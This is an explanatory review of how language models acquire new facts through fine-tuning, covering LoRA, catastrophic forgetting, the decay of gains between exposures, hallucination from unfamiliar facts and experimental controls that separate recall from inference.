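# Teaching language models new facts from small data streams: retaining the facts and generalising their relational structure

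## What does it mean to retain a new fact, and what does it mean to generalise from it?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It draws facts about the world from its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, and from its prompt, the text in front of it when it answers. The weights contain no information about anything that happened after training ended. A user can paste a new fact into the prompt, but the fact is gone when the conversation ends. A developer can also train the model further on text that states the fact, so that it can answer without having the text in its prompt. Researchers call this knowledge injection. *Scaling Laws for Hypernetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the term to K-BERT, K-Adapter and ERNIE, early projects that added structured knowledge to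 language models. The term now covers most attempts to train the facts in a body of text into the weights.

Knowledge injection can fail in two ways. The model may lose the fact when later training changes its weights, or it may retain the fact but be able only to repeat it.

### From a sentence to a change in the weights

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of new texts. Take the sentence "John's mother is Sarah". The model reads "John's mother is" and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If "Sarah" gets a probability of 0.001, its log-probability (the natural logarithm) is about −6.9; at 0.5 it is about −0.7. Each training step nudges the weights in the direction that raises this number. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the goal as

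$$\max_{\Phi} \sum_{(x,y)\in \mathcal{Z}} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_{\Phi}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where Φ stands for the weights, each pair (x, y) in the training set Z consists of a given text and the text that should follow it, and y with the subscript "<t" means the tokens before position t. Nothing in the formula refers to facts. It raises the probability of particular words after particular other words, so any ability to answer questions about Sarah's children has to come as a by-product.

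Full fine-tuning updates every weight, whereas low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains a small addition to it, so that W = W₀ + BA. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, with r very small. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with r = 8 then has about 65,000 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. Hu and colleagues report that the trainable part can be as small as 0.01% of the full weights on GPT-3.

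Experimenters usually write facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Sarah, mother of, John). A program can turn a triple into a sentence or a question, and triples that share a person or place form a graph. An exposure is one training step on a text that states the fact. In a stream, training items arrive in order and are not pooled later for joint training. In *Structural Abstraction as an Inductive Bias for Non-Stationary Language Model Training*, Rahmati, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2026) study the strict form, online continual learning, in which each example arrives once and no marker shows where one topic stops and the next starts. Their main experiments on relation graphs take five training steps on each batch before moving on, so a single arrival gives five exposures.

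### Repeating, rephrasing and inferring

Suppose a stream contains "John's mother is Sarah" and later "Jane's mother is Sarah" (an example from Rahmati and colleagues), but no text mentions John and Jane together. Four kinds of question then each test a different ability.

| Ability | Test | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the sentence | Complete "John's mother is ..." | Sarah |
| Answering a paraphrase | Who is John's mum? | Sarah |
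| Drawing an entailed conclusion | How are John and Jane related? | They are siblings |
| Drawing a probable conclusion | Do John and Jane share a first language? | Probably |

Repetition and paraphrase are both recall, because the training text stated the answer. The sibling and first-language questions test relational generalisation, because the model has to infer an unstated answer from relational structure, a pattern of relations that holds whoever the people are.

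The claim that John and Jane are siblings is an entailment. It must be true if the premises are true, provided that half-siblings count and that John and Jane are two different people. The answer about first language is a statistical generalisation, which is usually right but would be wrong if, for example, Sarah adopted Jane from abroad at the age of twelve. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) makes the same distinction using the example of Mary, who grew up in France and writes books in French. Any reader would take her for a native speaker.

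Current methods do worse the further a question is from the trained sentence. In *MedKIT*, Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) updated models with 283 recent findings from cancer medicine, each comparing two treatments for a given condition. Methods that keep fine-tuning the model as findings arrive gained on average 49 points on the question in its original form, 36 on paraphrases, and 19 when the question named the two treatments in the opposite order. They gained almost nothing on open questions that required reasoning with the finding or on requests for a treatment recommendation.

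Open questions are harder in any case, but their difficulty is not the main explanation for the drop. This can be checked with a fact-in-prompt reference, which is the original model's score when the fact is in its prompt. In Thede and colleagues' tests, putting the correct evidence in the prompt raised scores by roughly 20 to 50 points on every type of task. The models had only 4 or 8 billion weights, and larger ones may do better.

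Reversing a relation is a simple inference from a single premise (if John's mother is Sarah, Sarah has a child called John), but language models fail at it surprisingly often. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it identified Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not name her son. Training against revealing information about individuals might explain part of the gap, but Llama-1 models without such training were also better at naming the parent.

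Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared learning facts through fine-tuning with reading them in the prompt. They fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on descriptions of invented celebrities, with the name always before the description, and then asked for the name given the description. Accuracy was near zero, because the tuned model always preferred names that had appeared as targets during training. When the whole training set was in the prompt instead, the untuned model was almost perfect. So the model could reverse these facts when they were in its prompt, but not when it had learned them through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning alone did better than chance when the reversed fact belonged to a larger, coherent body of knowledge, possibly because the model could infer the answer indirectly from other training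 sentences.

### Missing facts and new people

"Generalise" is also ambiguous in a second way. The model has seen both John and Jane in training, along with every link in the graph except one. In benchmarks built from relation graphs, including one by Rahmati and colleagues, the relations stated in training are known edges and the held-out relation is an unknown edge. To recover the unknown edge, the model has to recall two facts from its weights and combine them.

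Applying a learned rule to new entities is a different task. If a prompt states that Omar's mother is Huda and that Lina's mother is Huda, the model needs only the sibling rule, not any stored facts about these people. A modern model very likely learned that rule in its original training. Failure on John and Jane is poor evidence that the model lacks the rule, because it may just be unable to apply the rule to the stored facts.

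In an intermediate case, training supplies one fact about a new item and the model has to infer the rest. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, describe this in a small network that had learned simple propositions about plants and animals. They taught it that a sparrow is a bird, mixing this fact in with the old examples, and it then answered correctly about what sparrows have and can do. The network represented the sparrow much as it represented the robin and the canary, so it gave the sparrow the properties those two shared. Where the robin and canary differed, its output was a compromise.

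Language models do not reliably do the equivalent. Lampinen and colleagues included categories for which the training text stated only the parent category. Models still struggled with questions about these categories after fine-tuning, and putting the training text in the prompt instead barely helped. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a close comparison, but language models do not automatically apply a category's properties to a new member.

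### Why storing and generalising pull against each other

The sparrow experiment depended on the old examples continuing to arrive. Without them, a network can quickly lose what it knew, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting or catastrophic interference. The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated it in 1989 by training a network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a one until it got them all right, and then on the 17 that include a two. Within five rounds of training on the twos, accuracy on the ones had fallen from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round it was zero (French, 1999, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*).

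People forget too, but less completely. In the classic human experiment, volunteers learned a list of word pairs, then a second list that paired the same cue words with new words. After mastering the second list, they could still recall more than half of the first. On a similar task, McCloskey and Cohen's network lost virtually all of the first list before it got a single item on the second list right.

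French's review reports that a network that fails every question about old material can sometimes relearn it very quickly, so a wrong answer does not prove that the knowledge is gone. It also reports that, in domains with a lot of internal regularity, a network already trained on a random sample of the domain showed no catastrophic interference from later items. Language models have had enormous amounts of training before they see a stream of new facts, so the 1989 figures are a poor guide to how much they will forget.

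Here, retention and forgetting refer to a model's behaviour, not to whether a fact has been erased. A model retains a fact if it can recall it after training on later material, and forgets a fact if it gets it wrong after previously answering it correctly. Rahmati and colleagues compute forgetting as a fraction of the facts the model has ever answered correctly. A model can therefore score well by learning very little, so the forgetting score should be reported with accuracy.

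Catastrophic forgetting and generalisation have the same cause. The network could apply what it had learned about the robin to the sparrow because it stored both in the same weights, with overlapping patterns of activity. McClelland and colleagues showed that this overlap also causes interference, using the example of a penguin, a bird that swims and cannot fly. When they trained the network on the penguin alone, it learned quickly but began to treat other animals as swimmers that could not fly. When they mixed the penguin into the old examples, the network learned much more slowly, with almost no interference. Giving each item its own separate pattern also reduces interference, but it prevents the network from using what it knows about the robin to infer facts about the sparrow.

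Their theory, complementary learning systems, is that the mammalian brain handles this conflict by dividing the work between two systems. The hippocampus stores individual episodes rapidly. The neocortex changes gradually and extracts the structure that many episodes share, while the hippocampus reinstates recent memories so that they mix with older ones. This would explain why damage to the hippocampus can wipe out recent memories and leave remote ones intact. The theory is about brains, and its computational support comes from small simulations. The argument that carries over to language models is that fast storage and slow extraction of structure make conflicting demands on a single set of weights.

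Engineers have borrowed both halves of the idea. Instance replay stores past training examples and mixes them into later training. This is a form of interleaving, and it requires keeping some of the stream. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, use the prompt as the fast store and the weights as the slow one. For the same performance, their models drifted up to 70% less from the original model, measured by the divergence between the two models' output probabilities. However, their models were learning tasks such as mathematics by reinforcement, and the result may differ for individual facts.

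### Three trade-offs

There are at least three trade-offs between learning and forgetting, although writers often refer to them as one. A method can do well on one of them and badly on another.

Within the new material, training that helps a model see the sibling pattern could make it worse at remembering who John's mother is. Rahmati and colleagues trained models on each text together with a copy in which placeholders hid the names. With this method, a 1.5-billion-weight model reached 40.9% accuracy on unknown edges, compared with 38.4% under instance replay (a relative gain of 6.54%). Its accuracy on known edges was 54.5%, compared with 55.2% under replay (a relative loss of 1.14%). In another model, SmolLM-1.7B, the method beat replay on both, so these results are only weak evidence that recall and inference must conflict.

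McCloskey and Cohen exposed a trade-off between learning new facts and retaining old ones. The old facts can be ones from earlier in the stream. In Thede and colleagues' experiments, continued fine-tuning gained up to 50 points on the latest findings but lost 20 to 30 on earlier ones. The old facts can also come from the model's original training. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, used LoRA to teach Llama-3.1-8B between 1 and 3,000 facts it did not know. Without extra training data, the model learned at least 98% of them, but in almost every configuration more of its other answers got worse than got better.

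A method can retain new facts over time without enabling a model to draw inferences from them. GRACE, which stores its updates in a lookup memory, kept its gains over time in Thede and colleagues' tests. On a separate set of Wikidata facts, it gained 75.5 points on the original questions but zero on paraphrases.

Training a model on new facts can also weaken its general abilities, such as following instructions or writing code. *MixSD* (2026) reports a clear trade-off between learning facts and keeping these abilities across four training sets and three model sizes. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) found that much of the apparent damage was a change in how the models answered. After they fine-tuned three models on 9,600 question-and-answer pairs per subject area, scores on four benchmarks that require a written answer fell by 35 points on average. Scores hardly changed on MMLU,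 a multiple-choice test that they scored from the probabilities of the options. Typical responses to instructions shrank from 190 words to 20, in line with the short answers in the training data.

LoRA is a popular remedy, and *MMKU-Bench* (2026), which tests models on images as well as text, found that it harmed general ability less than full fine-tuning did. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, LoRA also halved the decline, but it reduced the gain on the new facts from 15 points to 5. Their own remedy was to keep each model close to the original model's stored answers to a set of general instructions during fine-tuning. This cut the average decline over five benchmarks from 28.1 points to 2.4 with no loss in learning. But the stored answers contain none of the facts from earlier in a stream, so there is little reason to expect them to stop a model from forgetting that Sarah is John's mother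 when it trains on the next batch.

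## How do models learn a fact from a few exposures?

A single exposure raises the probability of the right answer, but usually by too little for the model to give that answer. Much of this gain then fades as the model trains on other text. Whether the model learns the fact depends on how much each exposure adds, how fast the gain fades and how soon the next exposure comes.

### What happens between exposures

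Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured this by adding new passages to the training data of OLMo, an open language model. OLMo's developers had released its training data and intermediate versions, so Chang and colleagues could resume training from several points, on the same data in the same order. They used GPT-4 to write 120 passages about things that do not exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Forty passages appeared ten times in identical words, once every 100 training steps. Another forty appeared ten times in different words each time, and the last forty appeared once. Each passage was a small part of a batch of about 4 million tokens, the set of texts used for a single update of the weights.

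The test measured the log-probability that the model assigned to the last few words of a sentence. Some test sentences came straight from the passage, some paraphrased it, and some required combining several of its statements. For all three types, the log-probability rose sharply within a few steps of an exposure and then fell until the next one. The gains were largest for sentences taken from the passage and smallest for those that required combining statements. The first exposure produced the largest gain, and later ones produced roughly equal gains.

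A model with 7 billion weights gained more per exposure than one with 1 billion. But a version of OLMo trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one trained on 170 billion. By contrast, the number of times children need to hear a word before they can say it drops exponentially as they grow, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026).

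To describe the fading, Chang and colleagues computed R(t), the share of a fact's total gain that remains t steps after its last peak. It fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of time:

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \log_{10}\left(\frac{t_2}{t_1}\right)$$

For the 7-billion-weight model after 500 billion tokens, a was 0.25 for exact sentences from the duplicated passages. The model therefore forgot quickly at first and then very slowly, losing a quarter of the gain between steps 10 and 100 and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000.

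Duplicates produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases on all three tests, but those gains faded faster, and the two groups ended at similar levels. In the same model, paraphrasing lowered the decay constant a from 0.25 to 0.21 on exact sentences and from 0.20 to 0.15 on combined statements. Chang and colleagues suggest that the faster forgetting of duplicates explains why removing them from training data improves models. However, in the version with the most training, gains on combined statements faded slightly faster after paraphrases than after duplicates. When they cut the batch to a sixteenth of its size, the difference between duplicates and paraphrases almost disappeared. Fine-tuning normally uses small batches, so slower forgetting may not be a good reason to paraphrase facts there.

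Training for longer on the same wording does not always help a model apply a fact, which is another reason to vary the wording. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), extending training on one repeated statement from 24 to 192 steps did not make a model any better at applying the fact. However, Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) show in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* that models can generalise from facts they memorised by repetition.

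If the line for R(t) continues downwards, the gain eventually falls to zero. Chang and colleagues call the time this takes the learnability threshold. A model that meets a fact at longer intervals than this would never learn it, however long training lasted. Ai2's *studying how models learn* uses the threshold to explain why larger and more varied datasets help, since popular facts come up often enough in them to be learned. For exact sentences from duplicated passages, the extrapolated line reaches zero after about 100 billion tokens with the normal batch size and about 3 billion with the small one. These are long extrapolations. The first figure corresponds to roughly 25,000 steps, but the experiment followed the facts for only about 1,500. It also measured probabilities and did not test whether the model could answer a question.

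### A worked example

*This is an illustration. The numbers are invented, except that the rate of fading is close to the one Chang and colleagues measured.*

Suppose the probability of "Sarah" after "John's mother is" starts at 0.001, and the fact counts as learned when it reaches 0.5. The log-probability has to rise from −6.9 to −0.7, a gain of 6.2. Each exposure adds g = 2, which multiplies the probability by about 7.4. If exposures are s steps apart, the share of the accumulated gain that survives until the next one is r = 1 − 0.25 log₁₀ s. The total gain just after the nth exposure is then

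$$G_n = g + r\,G_{n-1}, \qquad \text{which levels off at} \qquad \frac{g}{1-r} = \frac{2}{0.25 \log_{10} s}$$

The model learns the fact only if this limit is above 6.2, which requires log₁₀ s to be below 1.29, so the longest workable spacing is about 19 steps.

| Steps between exposures | Share of gain that survives | Limit of total gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 8.0 | Passes 0.5 at the sixth exposure |
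| 100 | 50% | 4.0 | Never rises above 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 25% | 2.7 | Never rises above 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 0% | 2.0 | Never rises above 0.007 |

The threshold Chang and colleagues describe is a spacing of 10,000 steps, where nothing carries over from one exposure to the next. But the model already cannot learn the fact at a spacing of 20 steps, even with a million exposures, because the gains level off too low. The threshold therefore greatly overstates how far apart exposures can be. The workable spacing is also sensitive to how fast the gains fade. If the model lost 20% of the gain for each tenfold increase in time, instead of 25%, the longest workable spacing would double to about 41 steps.

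A stream often has the opposite pattern, with several exposures in a row and then none. Under the same assumptions, four consecutive steps are enough to raise the probability above 0.5. But even if training brought it close to 1, it would fall to 0.18 after ten steps on other text and 0.03 after a hundred.

The numbers in this example will not hold for real facts, because the gain has to shrink as the probability approaches 1 and because the example treats each fact as independent of the others. Chang and colleagues expect the real threshold to depend on how many similar or related facts the data contain.

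### How many exposures does it take?

Published counts of the exposures a model needs to learn a fact range from a handful to thousands. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports on models with 360 million weights whose original training data included invented facts repeated at different rates. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which only require recognising the answer, rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. It rose quickly up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000.

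In fine-tuning, more exposures can make recall worse. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes a Llama model with 1 billion weights trained with LoRA for 100 passes over the same documents. Its recall of the facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, kept improving. A developer who tracked only perplexity would have trained for far too long.

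*Bidirectional LMs are Better Knowledge Memorizers?* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports the least encouraging result. Its benchmark, WikiDYK, contains 12,290 facts from Wikipedia's "Did you know" column between January 2022 and April 2025. After 1,000 exposures to each fact as a plain sentence, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.5% of direct questions correctly, down from 1.9% before training. In a smaller test with 1,000 facts, most scores kept rising until about 6,000 exposures.

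Zhang and colleagues were mainly interested in the type of model. Llama, like almost all current chatbots, is a causal model, which predicts each token only from the tokens before it. A bidirectional model fills in blanks using the text on both sides. Given "John's mother is Sarah", a causal model is trained to predict "Sarah" from "John", whereas a bidirectional model can also be trained to predict "John" from "Sarah". Flan-T5, a bidirectional model with only 770 million weights, answered 46% of the direct questions and 33% of the paraphrased ones. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same fill-in-the-blank task, answered 16% of the direct questions, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that the architecture matters as well as the task.

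It is hard to be sure that bidirectionality explains Flan-T5's advantage, because the WikiDYK experiments updated all of its weights but used LoRA for the larger Llama models, with different learning rates (the size of each training step). Causal models can also memorise facts under other conditions, as the same Llama model did in Pletenev and colleagues' experiments with up to 3,000 facts. The low scores on WikiDYK are probably due in large part to the number of facts and the mismatch between training on statements and testing with questions. Flan-T5's advantage also did not extend to inference, as it answered only 4% of the questions that required combining a new fact with one it had already learned.

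### Learning how to look up a fact

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked at what happens inside a model during these exposures. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and home city. The wording changed every time, and the tests used sentences the model had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by repeating a text.

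The models learned in three phases. They first quickly picked up overall frequencies, such as which birthplaces were common. They then stopped improving for a long time, at the best score possible from knowing those frequencies but nothing about any individual. They began to learn who was born where only after this plateau, whose length was almost proportional to the number of people in the data.

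Zucchet and colleagues trace the plateau to attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text. To recall a birthplace, the model has to move information from the person's name to the position where it gives the answer. Until it learns to do this, correcting a wrong answer mostly changes how the model processes irrelevant words, and has little effect on how it processes the name. They tested this by training new models with attention patterns copied from an earlier model. When the patterns came from after the earlier model's plateau, the new model had no plateau.

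When some people appeared in the training data more often than others, the plateau was shorter because the model could build the route using the frequent ones, but it learned about the rest more slowly. The best schedule started with a small group of people and then switched to everyone.

A finished language model has presumably built such routes already, so the plateau is unlikely to be the main obstacle to injecting a new fact. Zucchet and colleagues found a different obstacle when they fine-tuned a trained model on new people. Its accuracy on the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns hardly changed, and a toy network with no attention reproduced the collapse, so the damage seemed to be in the feed-forward layers, which work somewhat like a lookup table from names to attributes. Mixing old biographies into the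 training data helped the model recover but did not prevent the first drop.

The collapse may be less of a problem for small streams. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports that, in similar experiments, the collapse was shallower with fewer new people. In one type of model, accuracy on the old facts stayed above 90% with 125 or 250 new people.

Zucchet and colleagues also found that when the models began learning about individuals, they simultaneously began giving confident wrong answers about people who were not in their training data. These errors, called hallucinations, seem to be a by-product of learning to recall facts.

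### Unfamiliar facts are slower to learn and do more harm

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether fine-tuning a model on new facts makes it hallucinate more. They sorted questions by whether Google's PaLM 2 could already answer them. They put each question to the model in ten different prompts, collected the most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers for each prompt, and labelled the fact unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts and tested it on other questions, which it could answer only from what it had learned before fine-tuning.

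The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on the test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. After that, each further unknown fact it learned went with a drop in accuracy. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

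Here |D| is the number of training examples, and the two N's are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned. The fitted line explained 86% of the variation. The benefit of learning a known fact was about as large as the harm from learning an unknown one.

The harm was greatest when the training set contained only unknown facts. Between the early peak and the fiftieth pass, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8% on the whole test, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on questions that the original model had reliably answered correctly. Accuracy also fell on questions about relations absent from the training set, so learning where one place is located could affect an answer about who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model was learning a general tendency to give answers that its knowledge did not support. They tested only one model and counted any loss of accuracy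 as hallucination.

Stopping training early, removing the unknown facts, and replacing their answers with "I don't know" all protect the model's old knowledge. With the third remedy, accuracy on the questions the model answered stayed at 61.8% however long training lasted, though it left more than 40% of all questions unanswered. None of the three is much use for knowledge injection, because each works by keeping the model from learning the new facts.

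Models learn initially improbable facts slowly partly because the probability has further to rise. Raising a probability from 0.1 to 0.5 takes a gain of 1.6 in log-probability, while raising it from 0.00001 to 0.5 takes 10.8. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a later study of facts about terms from a medical vocabulary, a model was about 2.6 times as likely at any point in training to acquire a fact if it already had latent knowledge of it. But facts that a model initially knows little about still vary widely in how easily it learns them. *Autolearn* (2026) reports two facts on which a model initially scored close to zero. After three passes over questions and answers, it gave the right answer 54% of the time for one, about graphene, and 6% of the time for the other, about "banana" galaxies.

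### One surprising text can change unrelated answers

A model that learns a new fact can also apply it where it does not belong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on one odd text at a time, for 20 to 40 consecutive steps, alongside ordinary training data. In one text, people most often associated joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model also used "vermilion" for sand, polluted water and human skin.

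They repeated this with 1,320 texts built around 12 keywords, and measured how much more likely each keyword had become in unrelated sentences on the same theme. The best predictor of this spillover was the keyword's probability in its own text before training. Spillover occurred when that probability was below about 1 in 1,000, and there was very little above that. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama. In PaLM 2 it was already clear after three presentations, 20 steps apart. This is a problem for knowledge injection, because the facts worth injecting are usually ones the model finds unlikely.

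Spillover does not seem to be an unavoidable price of memorising. In PaLM 2 the two rose together over the first few steps, but in Llama and Gemma they did not. Placing the text in the prompt caused much less of it. Sun and colleagues also found two ways to reduce it while the model still learned the text:

- They rewrote the text to lead up to the surprising word through intermediate descriptions, so that the word itself was less of a surprise. On the 48 texts with the most spillover, this reduced it by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in the other two models. Plain paraphrasing helped less.
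- They discarded the largest 8% of the changes to the weights and kept the rest. This cut the median spillover in PaLM 2 by 96%, with no loss in its ability to predict Wikipedia text.

The second result is odd, because keeping only the largest changes is a common way to compress an update without losing what the model learned. Sun and colleagues do not know why the second remedy works. They studied only one or two texts at a time, so it is unclear how well either remedy would work on a stream of hundreds of facts.

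### More trainable weights, more facts and more damage

The number of weights that training can change also affects how much a model learns from its exposures. Zheng, Warichet and colleagues (2026), in *Learning New Facts with QLoRA*, tested this with map data from 14 small cities. They replaced every name with a code so that the model could not rely on facts from its earlier training. They then wrote 1,938 training questions, such as which road is nearest to a certain restaurant, and trained Qwen3-4B on the full set 100 times. QLoRA is a version of LoRA that stores the frozen original weights at lower precision to save memory. Its rank, the r in the formula for LoRA, sets how many weights training can change.

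To compare the methods fairly, Zheng and colleagues picked the point in each training run where accuracy on 900 reworded questions came closest to 95%. They then measured how much of the original model's average score remained on five tests covering coding, following instructions, truthfulness, general knowledge and reasoning.

| Method | Accuracy on reworded questions | General score remaining |
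|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 76% | 97% |
| QLoRA, rank 8 | 79% | 98% |
| QLoRA, rank 16 | 93% | 90% |
| QLoRA, rank 32 | 95% | 73% |
| QLoRA, rank 64 | 90% | 39% |

Low-rank training looks safe partly because the model learns less from it, which fits Shi and colleagues' results with LoRA. Raising the rank above 16 added almost no facts and greatly reduced the model's general ability. A smaller Qwen model trained with ordinary LoRA showed the same trade-off between ranks 8 and 32.

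Rank alone cannot explain the damage, because full fine-tuning can change every weight yet did about as little damage as rank 8. Full fine-tuning also used a learning rate one tenth of QLoRA's, and the models whose weights moved furthest lost the most general ability. Zheng and colleagues used the same learning rate for all four ranks, so a lower rate might have reduced the damage to the high-rank models.

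The same doubt applies to their comparison with mathematics. When they fine-tuned the model on 94,000 worked solutions, neither full fine-tuning nor QLoRA at ranks 16 and 32 lowered its general ability by more than 2.3 points. They suggest that practising an existing skill disturbs a model less than storing new facts does. But the QLoRA runs in mathematics made only one pass over the data, at a twentieth of the learning rate, which could explain much of the difference.

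## How can a test tell a memorised fact from an inference drawn from it?

A model can give a right answer without inferring it. If it correctly calls John and Jane siblings, it may have combined two facts about their mother, but it may also have seen the family in earlier training data or given the most common answer. Experimenters distinguish these explanations with controls, which are extra measurements that differ from the main test in one respect.

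### Six controls

Suppose a model has trained on texts about John's mother and Jane's mother, and an experimenter wants to know whether it has inferred that John and Jane are siblings.

| Control | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| Score the model before training | Training produced an answer that the model could already give |
| Use invented people and places | The model inferred something that it had in fact read in its original training data |
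| Ask in wording that the training text did not use | The model knows the fact, when it can only complete a sentence |
| Put the facts in the original model's prompt | Training failed, when the question was too hard for the model anyway |
| Compare the score with chance | The model knows the answer, when guessing would do as well |
| Train on similar text with its structure shuffled | The model learned a pattern, when any extra text about families would have raised the score |

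A model's score before training can be far from chance. *Memorization vs. Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) introduces Knowledge Update Playground, a benchmark of invented news about real people, companies and institutions. Its multiple-choice questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 14.2%, because the wrong options looked more plausible than the invented correct one. After plain training on the news it scored 20.0%, which is still below chance, so comparing the result only with chance would hide a gain of almost six points.

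The score a model can get by guessing also depends on the wrong options. Lampinen and colleagues chose wrong options that were true of something else in the training text, so a model could not succeed by picking familiar wording. Even a score above chance may not reflect inference. When they fine-tuned a model on 69 short syllogisms, it did somewhat better than chance at drawing the conclusions. They suggest that word association could explain part of this, since a model trained on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may assign a high probability to "All X include Z" without using any logic.

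A model that always answers yes to yes-or-no questions gets every true statement right, so Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, averaged accuracy over true and false statements. They taught 150 invented facts to eight models and found that the models could recognise a fact before they could produce it. When they changed a fact, the models gave the new answer to an open question but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. Asking the models only whether the new answer was correct would not have shown that they still accepted the old one.

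Invented entities are necessary because few people outside the companies know what the leading models were trained on. For *The Reversal Curse*, the experimenters used GPT-4 to generate names and descriptions of fictional celebrities, then paired names with descriptions at random. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains that random pairing avoids both conflict with the original training data and contamination from it. Lampinen and colleagues replaced the nouns, adjectives and verbs in a real hierarchy of 110 categories with made-up words, so that "dogs are mammals" became "gruds are abmes". This keeps the structure of real knowledge while hiding its content, although they suspect that nonsense words make it harder for a model to reason over a long prompt. Relabelling relations such as "mother of" also keeps the model from using what it has already learned about mothers.

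Questions in new wording can test inference as well as paraphrase. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught models invented facts, including that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. One of their questions is whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. To answer it, a model has to combine the new fact with what it knows about liquid nitrogen. A reply that only states the melting point recalls the fact without using it, so they grade answers both strictly and leniently.

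Under lenient grading, their original model scored 4% without the fact and 91% with the fact in its prompt, so almost all the questions were answerable. But this fact-in-prompt reference is not a true ceiling. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that language models tend to guess at random when the prompt also contains distracting premises. *ImplicitHop* (2026) reports that when 15 models could not write out their reasoning, they did poorly on long chains of links in a graph of 50 to 60 points, even though the prompt listed every link. A prompt with only the two facts about John and Jane is therefore an easier reference than one with the whole training set.

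Rahmati and colleagues trained a model on sentences with the names hidden. As a control, they recombined these masked sentences at random, so that the text covered the same relations without forming a coherent pattern. Shuffling lowered accuracy from 40.9% to 39.0% on relations held out of training, and from 54.5% to 47.6% on stated relations. Extra sentences about the same relations therefore do not explain the method's benefit. But plain fine-tuning scored 40.3% on held-out relations, which means that most of the difference there between shuffled and intact text is harm from the shuffling.

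### How much of a score can recall explain?

The premises themselves provide another check. *The following numbers are invented.* A model trained on many families recalls each person's mother 55% of the time, and it is right about 41% of sibling pairs. If its successes on the two premises are independent, it has both of them available in

$$0.55 \times 0.55 \approx 0.30$$

of cases. Even a model that always drew the right conclusion from two recalled premises would score only 30% this way, so something else must explain the rest.

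One possibility is that recall is not independent. If the model knows some families well and others not at all, both premises could be available in as many as 55% of cases. Another is that the model could answer many of the questions before training. Suppose that it scored 35% then. Let b be this earlier score, p the share of cases in which both premises are available, and i the share of those cases in which the model draws the right conclusion. If the earlier answers survive training and have nothing to do with which premises the model recalls, the expected score is

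$$S = b + (1-b)\,p\,i$$

| | No earlier knowledge | 35% before training |
|---|---|---|
| The model never infers | 0% | 35% |
| The model always infers when it can | 30% | 55% |

A score of 41% is much closer to 35% than to 55%. Solving for i gives about 0.31, so the model draws the conclusion in roughly three in ten cases where it has the premises and needs them. If both premises are available in 55% of cases, i falls to 0.17. i could also be zero, because training might have taught the model only that "siblings" is a common answer. A shuffled control that also scored 41% would support that explanation.

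Before any training on Rahmati and colleagues' benchmark, an instruction-tuned 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model scored 34.7% on held-out relations and 47.0% on stated ones. After plain fine-tuning, a model of this size scored 40.3% and 53.3%. The held-out score was 5.6 points higher, so someone who saw only the 40.3% might credit the training with far more inference than it produced.

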